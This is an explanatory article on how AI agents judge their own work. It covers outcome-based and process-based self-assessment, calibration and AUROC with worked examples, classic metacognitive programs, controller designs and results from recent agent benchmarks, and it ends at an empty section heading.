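# How AI agents assess their own reasoning: judging by outcomes and judging by process

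## What it means for an agent to judge its own work

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. It acts, observes the result, and uses that observation to choose its next action. Most current agents consist of a language model and a harness, which is the ordinary code that prompts the model, runs the commands it writes and feeds the output back to it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as model plus harness. An agent working unsupervised has to judge for itself whether it is on the right track, whether to keep thinking and whether it has finished. Self-assessment means making these judgements. It can draw on results, such as a passing test, or on the reasoning that led to them.

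A small repair to Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a job is finished. The site's search left out identifiers for books from Project Runeberg, so a coding agent wrote a one-line patch that added the missing field to the list of fields the search fetches. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how two other agents reviewed the patch. The first ran the same model as the coding agent and could read the code but not run the tests. It put the chance of a correct fix at 85% because the new line matched the way the code handles other providers' identifiers. The second, told to look for bugs, followed the data one function further and found that the code that assembles the reply leaves the new field out. It put the chance at 25%, and the patch did fail.

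A run's trajectory is the full record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome using the example of a flight-booking agent. The trajectory may end with the agent announcing that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified determines the outcome of a bug fix by running the project's tests, and a patch passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Anything that returns this kind of verdict is a verifier, including a test suite, a proof checker or a trained model. A deployed agent often has no complete verifier available when it must decide whether to stop.

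### The object level and the meta level

Psychologists developed terms for this while studying how people supervise their own memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which monitors and directs the object level and keeps an updated model of it. In the Open Library repair, opening files and editing the list of fields is object-level work, while judging whether the edit is enough is meta-level work. Meta-reasoning is the general term for reasoning about one's own reasoning, including deciding what to compute next and when to stop.

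Information flows between the levels in two directions. In monitoring, the meta level receives information from the object level and updates its model. In control, the meta level changes what the object level does by starting, continuing or ending an action. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Speaking alone returns no information, so a system that only issues commands has no way to detect whether they worked. They illustrated the whole loop with a student preparing for an exam. The student decides what level of mastery will be good enough (the "norm of study"), works on an item, judges how well they have learned it, and moves on once that judgement, which can be wrong, reaches the norm.

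Language-model agents run the same loop with very simple software. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026), the prompt for shell tasks tells the model to write a thought and then an action on every turn. The action is either one shell command or the word "submit", to be used when the model believes the task is complete. Choosing "submit" is control, and monitoring is whatever happened in the model beforehand to make that choice more likely than another command. One model writes both the commands and the verdict on them, so the levels are roles it plays at different moments, not separate parts of the software. Older AI programs often kept the levels separate, and some calculated the value of computation, which is the expected net gain from one more step of thinking. The student's norm also has a counterpart. In a harness that Anthropic described in March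 2026, a coding agent and an evaluating agent negotiated what "done" would mean for each chunk of work before the coding agent wrote any code.

Nelson and Narens also drew the loop with one direction missing, and both incomplete versions occur in agents. A harness that halts every run after ten turns, whatever has happened by then, has control without monitoring. They called monitoring without control "spylike", because the mechanism has information about the system but cannot affect it. This is the case when a researcher predicts failure from a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and never passes the prediction on. Much of the research on self-assessment is about the size of the gap between the information a system contains about its own success and what the agent reports or acts on.

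A model's self-reports also need careful interpretation. Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own thinking, and compared introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer trusted the view, whereas a specialist in optics studies where the telescope is accurate and where it distorts. An agent's report that it is "85%" confident should be examined in the same way. It is harder still to determine whether such a report is introspection, which requires that the report be accurate and that the internal state it describes caused it.

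The usual word for this is metacognition, but writers on language models use it loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey from Yale University by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), found no agreed definition. Many papers use the word only for a model reviewing and revising its answer. Others use it for an assessment of competence based on internal representations, or for a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Psychologists had the same problem earlier. In 1987, according to IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, the psychologist Ann Brown called metacognition a "many-headed monster of obscure parentage". "Monitoring" and "control" are more precise terms because each refers to one half of the loop.

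### Outcome and process

In outcome-based self-assessment, an agent judges its work by the actual or expected result, while in process-based self-assessment it judges the work by the steps or internal states that produced it. With the Open Library patch, the agent could judge by outcome by running a search and looking for the identifier in the reply, or by process by re-examining the assumption that the site will return any field it fetches.

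The terms "process-based" and "outcome-based" come from an argument about training. In 2022 Ought, a nonprofit research lab, placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum between the two. Process-based systems break a task into steps that people can understand and supervise, while outcome-based systems learn end to end, with supervision of the final result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) then compared the two kinds of supervision on school arithmetic problems. The terms become ambiguous when applied to judging, because "process-based" can describe what the judge evaluates, what evidence it looks at, or what labels it learned from.

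The thing judged and the evidence can vary independently. In the table, a probe is a small classifier that reads some property from activations.

| | Evidence: the result | Evidence: the written steps | Evidence: activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judging the result** | Run the tests on the patch | Read the trajectory so far and forecast whether the patch will pass | Use a probe that predicts whether the run will pass |
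| **Judging the reasoning** | Take a passing test as a sign that the diagnosis was right | Check each step for a mistake | Use a probe that flags steps containing a mistake |

Concluding that a diagnosis is sound because a test passes is the least reliable of these inferences, since a patch can pass for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) uses two prompts to separate the two kinds of judgement for a single action. The "value" prompt asks for the probability that the agent will complete the task in its remaining steps if it takes this action and then carries on as usual. The "progress" prompt asks whether the action contributed anything useful, and adds that later success "does not make an unnecessary detour useful". If a coding agent opens the wrong module with forty turns left, the value may still be high because the agent has ample time to recover, even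 though the action made no progress. The same question is also posed with different amounts of evidence, either the trajectory up to the action alone or also what happened afterward.

A forecast of success straddles the divide. Kaddour and colleagues call it P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", and define it as

P(IS) = P(an agent running model M succeeds at task t | I)

where I is the information available at the moment of asking. The forecast always concerns an outcome. But I may contain only the task description and the existing code, or half a trajectory, or a finished patch, so the forecast may rest on the process, on the result or on neither. People make such judgements at all these stages too. The article on metacognition in the OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists feelings of knowing before an effort, feelings of error or confusion during it, and feelings of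 being right afterwards.

What a model learns about judging reasoning also depends on its training labels, which are easy to overlook because they aren't visible after training. Uesato and colleagues trained two reward models that read the same kind of written solutions and scored them one step at a time. For the outcome reward model, every step carried the label of the final answer, correct or incorrect. For the process reward model, human annotators marked the first major mistake, and every step from that point on counted as incorrect. If a five-step solution had a major error at step three and a second error at step five that happened to cancel it, the final answer would be correct. The outcome reward model would then learn that all five steps are correct, while the process reward model would learn that only the first two are.

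Even the process labels relied on outcomes. The annotators had a reference solution, and they could label a step a major mistake if "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing it.

The confusion does the most damage with probes. A probe reads activations, which are about as close to the process as evidence gets, but researchers usually train probes to predict outcomes. Mammen and colleagues trained theirs on one label per run, which recorded whether the agent succeeded according to the benchmark's automatic checks. A probe trained this way picks up whichever internal patterns tended to accompany success. These may include signs of sound reasoning, but they may also include signs that the task was easy. If the checks let bad work through, the probe will tend to give that work high scores too.

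This matters most for open-ended tasks, such as original research, where nobody can define a complete test of success in advance. Ought argued for process-based systems partly because they could help where outcomes are unavailable, as in long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. Reading activations does not by itself give a probe that advantage if the probe was trained on test results, and a step checker may not have it either if its annotators needed an answer key.

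### Calibration and discrimination

A judge's scores can be good in two different ways, whatever evidence it uses. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the runs it scores at 70% will succeed. Discrimination is how reliably successes get higher scores than failures, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall.

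Suppose an agent makes ten bug fixes and states a confidence after each. Six succeed and four fail.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Failures | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs:

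- In 12 pairs the success has 90% and the failure 60%. These count 1 each, which makes 12.
- In 2 pairs the success has 60% and the failure 90%. These count 0.
- In the other 10 pairs the scores are equal. These count a half each, which makes 5.

The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71.

For calibration, the usual figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the runs into bands of confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by its share of the runs:

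ECE = 5/10 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 5/10 × |0.60 − 0.40| = 0.15

Kaddour and colleagues use a cruder measure of overconfidence, average confidence minus overall success rate. In this example, it is 75% minus 60%, or 15 points. This matches the ECE only because the agent is overconfident in both bands. If it were overconfident in one band and underconfident in the other, the errors would partly cancel in this measure but not in the ECE. Papers often also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). It reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Here it is 0.225.

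A second agent reports 60% confidence on each of the same ten runs. Six succeed, so its calibration error is zero. But all 24 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help in choosing which patches to check again. A third agent reports 99% on every success and 95% on every failure. Its AUROC is 1, but its average confidence is 97.4% against a success rate of 60%, and anyone who trusted those numbers would accept all ten patches.

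Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. With a record of past runs, an engineer can map estimates of 99% and 95% to more accurate ones, but no mapping can separate successes from failures if the agent always reports 60%. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate may improve calibration a lot, but it doesn't change the AUROC, because the runs stay in the same order. For this reason, when a change of prompt lowers an agent's confidence, Kaddour and colleagues check whether confidence fell further on the failures than on the successes. Which property an agent needs depends on the decision. A rule such as "submit once confidence passes 80%" requires good calibration, while choosing the best of five candidate patches requires only discrimination.

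An AUROC also depends on which runs are paired. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two repairs to Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent attempts each repair ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy repair and 0.9 for the hard one. The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and 18 are ties, so its AUROC is 0.90. Among attempts at the same repair, every score is equal, so the AUROC is 0.5. Such a score could help an agent choose which repair to take on, but it can't help the agent decide whether to abandon an attempt already under way.

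## Programs that monitor and direct their own reasoning

AI researchers built programs with an explicit meta level long before language models existed. These programs did narrow jobs, such as reading made-up stories or crossing a small grid, and their designers specified by hand what counted as a failure, what could have caused it and which repairs were possible. People can therefore inspect the whole loop of monitoring and control, which they can rarely do with a language model. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 36 designs that keep a record of their own processing. Many of the designers had borrowed directly from human psychology instead of building on earlier programs, and the field had no shared benchmarks.

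### Explaining a failed expectation

Meta-AQUA is a program that reads simple stories and tries to explain why things happen in them. In *Introspective multistrategy learning*, Cox and Ram (1999) gave it automatically generated stories. As it reads, Meta-AQUA stores a trace of its reasoning that records the conditions that allowed each decision, the basis for the choice and the result. It also has a library of general patterns for how reasoning goes wrong, each with suggested changes to the program's knowledge.

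In one story the police dog barks at a vase, and Meta-AQUA goes through these steps:

1. Its stored knowledge limits barking to living things that threaten the dog. A vase isn't alive, so the sentence is an anomaly. The program adopts the only explanation it has, that the vase somehow threatened the dog.
2. A later sentence gives the real reason, which is that the dog detected marijuana. The program compares the explanation it expected with the one it got, registers a contradiction and stops reading.
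3. It uses the type of failure to look up a pattern in the library and fits that pattern to the trace. This yields three faults. The definition of barking was too narrow, the correct explanation was missing from memory, and the threat explanation came up in a situation where it doesn't apply.
4. From these faults it sets two learning goals. One is to reconcile the vase with the definition of barking. The other is to separate the two explanations, so that each comes up in the right circumstances.
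5. A planner then puts the available learning algorithms in order. The program first widens the definition of barking, then generalizes the new explanation to dogs and containers, stores it, and finally re-indexes the two explanations against each other.

The order in the last step matters because the index depends on the definition. If the program indexed first, it would file both explanations under a definition that was about to change. After the repair, when a dog in another story barks at a refrigerator, Meta-AQUA predicts contraband before the text mentions any.

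The program detects the problem from an outcome, a wrong prediction, but that alone does not show which of the three pieces of knowledge to change. To identify it, the program needs the trace, which is evidence about process. Even the trace can leave the cause unclear. In another story, the dog barks at a rug, which is neither alive nor a container, so the program retrieves no explanation. When the story supplies the drug explanation, the trace is consistent with two causes: the program never had this explanation, or it had it and failed to find it. Meta-AQUA first treats the explanation as new. It discovers the older copy only when it tries to store the result, and then merges the two under "hiding place", a category that covers both vases and rugs.

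Cox and Ram compared the full program with a version that applied its learning algorithms in random order and a version that learned nothing. The program earned a point for raising a question about an odd or interesting event, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researcher judged the answer correct. On one run of 24 stories the totals were:

| | Planned learning | Random order | No learning |
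|---|---|---|---|
| Questions raised | 38 | 38 | 32 |
| Correct answers | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Total points | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| Learning episodes | 8 | 26 | 0 |

All three versions detected anomalies about equally often. The random version had three times as many learning episodes as the version that planned its learning, but gave only about a quarter as many correct answers. On one story it scored below the version that never learned, because one badly ordered repair can undo another. Cox and Ram chose this run because it had the most interactions between learning methods, so it probably shows the effect near its largest. They also report a significant advantage for planned learning over their whole evaluation.

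However, both learning versions of Meta-AQUA kept the diagnosis and differed only in how they chose repairs, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the diagnosis itself helped. Meta-AQUA also had favorable conditions, because the story generator always supplied the correct explanation eventually. Cox and Ram did not implement the algorithm's final step, which was to check whether a repair had worked.

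### Note, assess, guide

Michael Anderson and Donald Perlis, at the University of Maryland, started with a different problem, which they called brittleness. A system that works as designed may fail completely after a small change that nobody planned for. They cite a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race sponsored by the US military's research agency, that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. The vehicle could have detected a problem without seeing the fence, by checking whether it was moving forward as expected.

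*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) proposes a remedy called the metacognitive loop. A program notes an anomaly (a departure from what it expected), assesses what kind of anomaly it is, and puts a response in place. In the paper's example, someone is waiting at a restaurant for a friend due at noon. The reasoner's knowledge base, its store of current beliefs, includes the expectation that it will see the friend at 12:00. At noon, this expectation becomes an assertion that the friend is there, but the reasoner perceives that the friend is not. A rule for spotting direct contradictions flags the pair. The reasoner then compares the anomaly with a stored list of types, finds that it matches a missed appointment, and takes the first response listed for that type, which is to phone the friend. If nothing on the list matches, the reasoner can ask for help, use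 trial and error, put the problem on hold, give up or ignore it.

The diagnosis here is much shallower than Meta-AQUA's because Anderson and Perlis wanted the loop to be simple and fast, so that the program would not get stuck in the loop itself. Their logic attaches a time to every inference, which lets the loop monitor its own efforts as well. If enough time passes with no progress on a goal, the program treats that as an anomaly too and has to drop the goal, postpone it or seek help.

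They tested the idea on reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Each learner took 10,000 actions on an eight-by-eight grid with rewards in two opposite corners. Then the reward values changed abruptly. The bigger the change, the worse ordinary learners recovered. A crude version of the loop tracked three expectations (average reward per turn, average time between rewards, and the reward in each square) and relearned from scratch after three violations. It did better than the ordinary learners when the change was large.

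A more refined version responded differently to different anomalies. If rewards only took longer to arrive, it temporarily made the learner explore more, on the assumption that the learner was going round in circles. If that failed, or if the rewards were far from their expected values, it triggered complete relearning. This version did best overall but underperformed after medium-sized changes, presumably because these make it hardest to choose between a small adjustment and a fresh start.

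The loop can detect a problem only if the problem violates one of its expectations. A coding agent that expects its tests to pass will detect a failing test, but will get no signal about a feature that no test covers. This dependence on expectations is one reason to classify self-assessment methods by their underlying algorithm. Test-based methods compare performance with a standard, as the grid learner does with its expected rewards. Learning-based methods train a predictor on past experience, and knowledge-based methods reason from stored facts about the system, such as the failure patterns in Meta-AQUA's library. Many systems mix the three.

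### When another step of thinking is worth its cost

Neither design calculates whether more thinking is worthwhile. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave an exact answer to that question by treating a computation as an action with a cost and a benefit:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after the computation − value of the best action now − cost of the computation

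Suppose that an agent must choose between two fixes for a bug. Option A is worth 0.60. Option B is worth 0.9 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0.4, which averages 0.525, so without further thought the agent should choose A. Now suppose that it can first run a check that reveals which kind of option B is. With probability 0.25 the check reveals the good kind and the agent switches to B. Otherwise it stays with A. The expected value becomes

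0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.675

The check adds 0.075 in value before subtracting the value of the resources it uses. It is worth doing if those resources are worth 0.05, but not if they are worth 0.10. All of the benefit comes from cases where the agent changes its choice. The check would have no value if B could never be worth more than 0.55, however much the agent learned about B.

The calculation assumes a perfect check, but self-assessment is seldom perfect. An agent checking its own work might approve B 80% of the time when B is good and 30% of the time when it is bad, which gives a respectable AUROC of 0.75. It would then approve B 42.5% of the time, and in those cases B would be worth about 0.635 on average, only slightly more than A. An agent that follows this verdict can expect 0.615, a gain of 0.015. That is one-fifth of the gain from a perfect check, and less than the 0.05 deducted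 for checking. Weak monitoring therefore makes control less valuable even when the agent acts on it correctly.

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so practical programs use estimates that take little computation and usually look one step ahead. Anderson and Perlis objected that methods which assume meta-reasoning takes almost no time have no way to respond when it takes longer. A language-model agent would have to base its estimates on forecasts of its own success, and these can be far off, as when the reviewer gave the failing Open Library patch an 85% chance. The same comparison applies to aborting a run when a predictor that reads the model's activations forecasts failure.

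Some agents spend too much before they start. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe a home page with two email links, where the instruction is to give the second link the same icon as the first. The edit takes two lines, yet a capable agent may spend several minutes re-reading the icon library and the structure of a project it has already edited many times. To measure such waste, they add up an agent's time, tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls and files read, each with a weight, and compare the total with the lowest cost that would still succeed reliably:

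redundancy = (actual cost − minimum sufficient cost) / minimum sufficient cost

On the scale for wasted effort, 0 means no waste and 4 means that the agent spent five times what the task needed. In the E3 method (estimate, execute, expand), the agent estimates which files, tools and steps the task requires, tries the smallest plan that could work, and widens the plan only if verification fails. E3 and its strongest rival both succeeded on all 121 simulated code edits, but E3 had 85% lower cost and inspected 92% fewer files. The saving was 16% against a rival that already adapted how much it retrieved. The simulator holds constant whether the agent can make the edit, so these figures compare policies for choosing what to read, not the ability of models. In a companion test, a live agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also read more than it needed, but the excess was smaller.

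E3 can risk an optimistic first guess because a failed check will correct it. In the live test, the check was the project's own test suite. An agent without such a check would have no signal to expand a plan that was too small, and the result would be poor.

### A controller that directs other workers

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta, is the fullest recent attempt to separate the two levels in a language-model agent. It starts from the choices that accumulate in a long run. For example, a mathematics agent may have a proof whose main argument looks sound but whose central lemma, an intermediate result the proof relies on, is unverified. The agent can try to prove the lemma, have the existing argument checked or try another approach. In most agents, the model makes that decision in the middle of the work, with the entire history in its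 context.

In their agent, a controller makes the decision. Workers do the task, each of them either a single model call or a coding agent with tools. The system stores every worker's output permanently, but between decisions the controller keeps only a short written account of the run, called the state, which it rewrites each time. A control cycle has four stages, and the controller can look up stored outputs during any of them.

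| Stage | What it works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The previous state and the new outputs | A verdict on each new output, and an updated state |
| Propose | The updated state | A list of things to do next |
| Evaluate | The list and the remaining budget | One chosen option |
| Dispatch | The chosen option | Instructions and background material for each worker, or an order to stop |

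In the proof example, Assess would record that one lemma is unverified. Propose might list checking the lemma, repairing it and making a fresh attempt. Propose isn't given the remaining budget, so that it can list promising ideas even if they would use a lot of resources. Evaluate might favour the check, because a flaw in the lemma would make further work on this proof pointless. Here the model answers Russell and Wefald's question by weighing benefits against resources in words instead of calculating them. Dispatch then writes the instruction and selects which earlier outputs the worker will see, which may be none for a fresh attempt.

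The agent stops by naming a stored output as its final answer, and it can't write a new one at that point. For the reasoning tasks, the Assess prompt has the controller label each candidate as likely correct, having gaps or fundamentally flawed, and recommend stopping only if it would "stake the run" on a candidate. Otherwise the default is to continue, on the grounds that workers tend to rate answers with subtle errors highly. The prompt sets a standard for stopping similar to the exam student's "norm of study".

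Deliberation has to pay for itself, because controller calls and worker calls come out of one budget:

budget next cycle = budget now − controller calls − worker calls

For comparison, Dahal and colleagues built a "direct control" agent with the same workers and the same ways of delegating and stopping. It chooses each action in a single call, with the full history as input. They ran both agents with three models on four benchmarks. IMO ProofBench-Advanced has 30 olympiad-style proof problems, ARC-AGI-2 has 120 visual puzzles, and LongCoT-mini has 507 long chains of reasoning with checkable answers. ProgramBench has 200 tasks, each requiring an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. Agents had 100 model calls per problem on the first three benchmarks and 1,200 on ProgramBench. The table gives the score under direct control, then under four-stage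 control.

| Model | ProofBench-Advanced | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Four-stage control scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by about four points on average. Some margins were tiny, with GPT-5.5 solving two more of the 507 problems on LongCoT-mini and Opus solving three more of the 120 puzzles on ARC-AGI-2. The consistency is more persuasive than any one figure, although the comparisons aren't independent because they share models and problems.

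With GPT-5.5, the four-stage system scored 71.5% on ProgramBench, against 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Only 7.8 points of that 13.5-point lead come from the four stages, because direct control with the same workers already scored 63.7%. The remaining 5.7 points come from other differences between the systems. With Opus 4.8, the lead over Anthropic's Claude Code was only 1.7 points.

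Whether four-stage control beat direct control depended on the call budget. With Opus 4.8 on ProgramBench, four-stage control scored lower at 400 calls (56.6% against 62.7%) but higher at 1,200 (67.2% against 65.3%). With GPT-5.5, four-stage control also started slightly behind and then pulled ahead. In a short run, four stages of deliberation use up calls needed for the task itself.

Four-stage control used nearly its whole call allowance with every model, but with GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 216 of its 1,200 calls (18%). Its score stayed near 64% however large the allowance was. Stopping there was a poor control decision, since the same model scored another seven or eight points under different direction. But extra calls alone don't explain the difference. With Opus 4.8, direct control went from 376 to 768 calls as its allowance grew, and its score rose by less than three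 points.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the design helped. Four-stage control differs from direct control in three ways: it splits each decision into stages, replaces the full history with a compact state, and gives the controller its own access to stored work. On the longest proof runs with Opus 4.8, the direct controller's history passed one million characters, while the compact state stayed in the thousands or tens of thousands. Language models have trouble finding relevant details in very long inputs, so much of the gain could come from the shorter input, with the four stages adding little. The obvious test would be to run a direct controller from a compact state. Dahal and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. They also matched the agents on the number of calls but not on tokens or time, so the results don't show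 which design is more efficient.

### Finding a correct answer and submitting it

A final score hides two different kinds of failure. In one run no worker ever produces a correct proof. In another a correct proof is sitting in storage, and the agent submits a flawed revision of it. Dahal and colleagues separate the two by grading the intermediate answers as well as the final one. Coverage is the share of runs in which a correct answer appears at all, and selection is the share of those runs in which the agent submits a correct one:

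success = coverage × selection

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, produces a correct answer in 80 of them, and submits a correct answer in 60. Coverage is 80%, selection is 75% (60 of 80) and success is 60%. The agent needs better problem-solving or wider exploration to fix the 20 failures in which no correct answer appeared, and better judgement to fix the 20 in which it had a correct answer but didn't submit it. Separating the two kinds of failure requires an answer key or marking scheme, which these benchmarks have. Dahal and colleagues left this analysis out for ProgramBench, which had no comparable method for grading half-built programs.

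Much of the benefit of four-stage control came from better coverage, the share of runs in which a correct solution appeared. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, coverage rose by 20 percentage points on ProofBench-Advanced and 10 points on LongCoT-mini. Workers also built more on each other's output. In the Gemini proof runs, the number of worker outputs roughly doubled, while the number of recorded links from earlier outputs to later ones grew about tenfold.

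To find out whether the agent could recognize a correct answer, the researchers compared the confidence rating that each worker gave at the end of its output with the verdict that the controller recorded during Assess. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, worker confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while the controller's verdicts reached 0.88. The same model produced both the ratings and the verdicts, so the written proofs contained enough evidence for it to tell good ones from bad, but the workers' ratings of their own proofs barely reflected that evidence.

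How far this generalizes is less clear. The gap was similarly large for Gemini on ARC-AGI-2, smaller for the other two models, and almost absent for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini. The direct controller issues no verdicts, so we can't tell whether its implicit judgement was any worse. The definition of this AUROC also allows pairs of candidates from different problems, so part of the 0.88 could come from recognizing which problems are hard, as with the two Django repairs.

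Agents usually submit a candidate answer from the end of their longest chain of work. In about three-quarters of the runs on ARC-AGI-2 and LongCoT-mini, that chain ended in several candidates. The researchers compared each submission with a random pick from those candidates, counting only runs that contained a correct answer. On ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.5, four-stage control beat the random pick by 11 percentage points and direct control beat it by 3. On LongCoT-mini, the two designs performed about equally well with Opus 4.8, and direct control did slightly better with Gemini.

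Extra checking can also do harm. On the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, four-stage control did worse than direct control. In some of the runs that the researchers sampled, the agent reached the right answer and then abandoned it after further review. The value of a computation is negative in such cases, even if it takes no time or compute, because an error-prone second check can replace a good answer with a bad one.

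### When monitoring does not change what a model does

In the Meta experiments the harness makes the controller record a judgement and then act. Models working without such a harness may have a judgement and make no use of it. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models for this with 524 questions across six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. On five of the six sets, the model answers a question and then decides whether to keep the answer or withdraw it. The main measure is

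withdraw delta = withdrawal rate on wrong answers − withdrawal rate on right answers

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a delta of 40 points. A delta near zero means withdrawals carry no information about correctness.

Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 39.4. Five others, four of them Gemini models, kept nearly all their answers on every set. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even though nearly all of them were right. The remaining models had mixed profiles. Accuracy did not predict the delta well. Among the 19 models other than R1, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for delta.

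In the sixth set, the model first chooses whether to answer directly, ask for a hint, or decline. A correct direct answer earns full credit, asking for a hint earns at most half, and declining earns a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (delta of 27.9 points) answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli describes them as models that monitor but do not regulate. Haiku 4.5 (delta of 31.6 points) answered directly 84.7% of the time and asked for a hint 13.9% of the time.

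This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Under these payoffs, a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet scored 0.910 on the 72 questions, which implies about six wrong answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.837, which implies about eleven. Even if the models had foreseen these errors and asked for hints on exactly those questions, Sonnet's percentage score would have risen by only about four points and GPT-5.4's by about eight. A strong model can therefore come close to the best policy by nearly always answering directly, however well or badly it monitors itself. The two decisions also draw on different information, since a model may be able to spot a flaw in an answer it has written without being able to foresee that flaw from the question. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdraw delta and the rate of direct answers was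 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57, which is too wide to show whether the two are related.

Small numbers of errors affect the deltas as well. Sonnet's largest delta, 93 points, comes from a set of 88 questions on which it was right 97.7% of the time and withdrew both of its wrong answers. This one set supplies nearly half of its five-set average. Several of the Gemini models have the same problem, since a model that makes one or two mistakes on a set has few chances to show that it can catch them. Cacioli gave each model the questions once, so the size of the random variation is unknown.

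Six questions in the learning set contain deliberate traps. Of the 20 models, 17 got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet that each was correct. That result is too uniform to put down to chance. Whatever misled the models about the answers seems to have misled their judgement of those answers too.

Cacioli interprets the profile of the models that keep every answer as consistent with monitoring without control, the "spylike" arrangement that Nelson and Narens described. The profile is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that has no information about which of its answers are wrong will keep them all, and so will a model that has good information but doesn't use it. Distinguishing the two requires measuring that information independently of the model's decisions, for example from its activations.

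## Judging success from tests and rewards

An agent that can run a test doesn't have to rely on its own sense of whether an answer is right. It makes an attempt, runs the test, reads the verdict and revises, and it repeats this until the test passes or the budget runs out. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a well-known early version for language-model agents. One cycle works like this:

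1. An actor, which is a language model, attempts the task and leaves a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the trajectory, often with nothing more than pass or fail.
3. After a failure, another model call reads the trajectory and the score, and writes a note about what went wrong and what to do differently.
4. The note goes into a memory that holds one to three notes, the environment resets, and the actor tries again with the notes in its prompt.

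The model's weights never change, so anything the agent learns between attempts is in those notes. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, the evaluator was very crude. It counted an attempt as a failure if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. Even so, the agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts.

The agent wrote up to six of its own tests for each programming problem. With GPT-4, this improved results on one set of Python problems and made them slightly worse on another.

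| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by GPT-4 alone | 80% | 80% |
| Solved with Reflexion | 91% | 77% |
| Programs that passed the agent's tests but were wrong | 1.4% of passes | 16.3% of passes |
| Programs that failed the agent's tests but were right | 40% of failures | 59% of failures |

On MBPP, about one in six programs that passed the tests were faulty, and the agent stopped and submitted them. Failures were even less reliable, since most of the programs that failed were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider a false pass worse than a false failure, because after a false failure the agent can still notice that the test is wrong and keep its program.

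The researchers also removed the tests. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%, but an agent that reflected without running tests solved only 52%. It had no test results to show when to stop, so it kept editing programs that already worked. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, but the same pattern soon appeared in larger experiments.

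### Revising without a verdict

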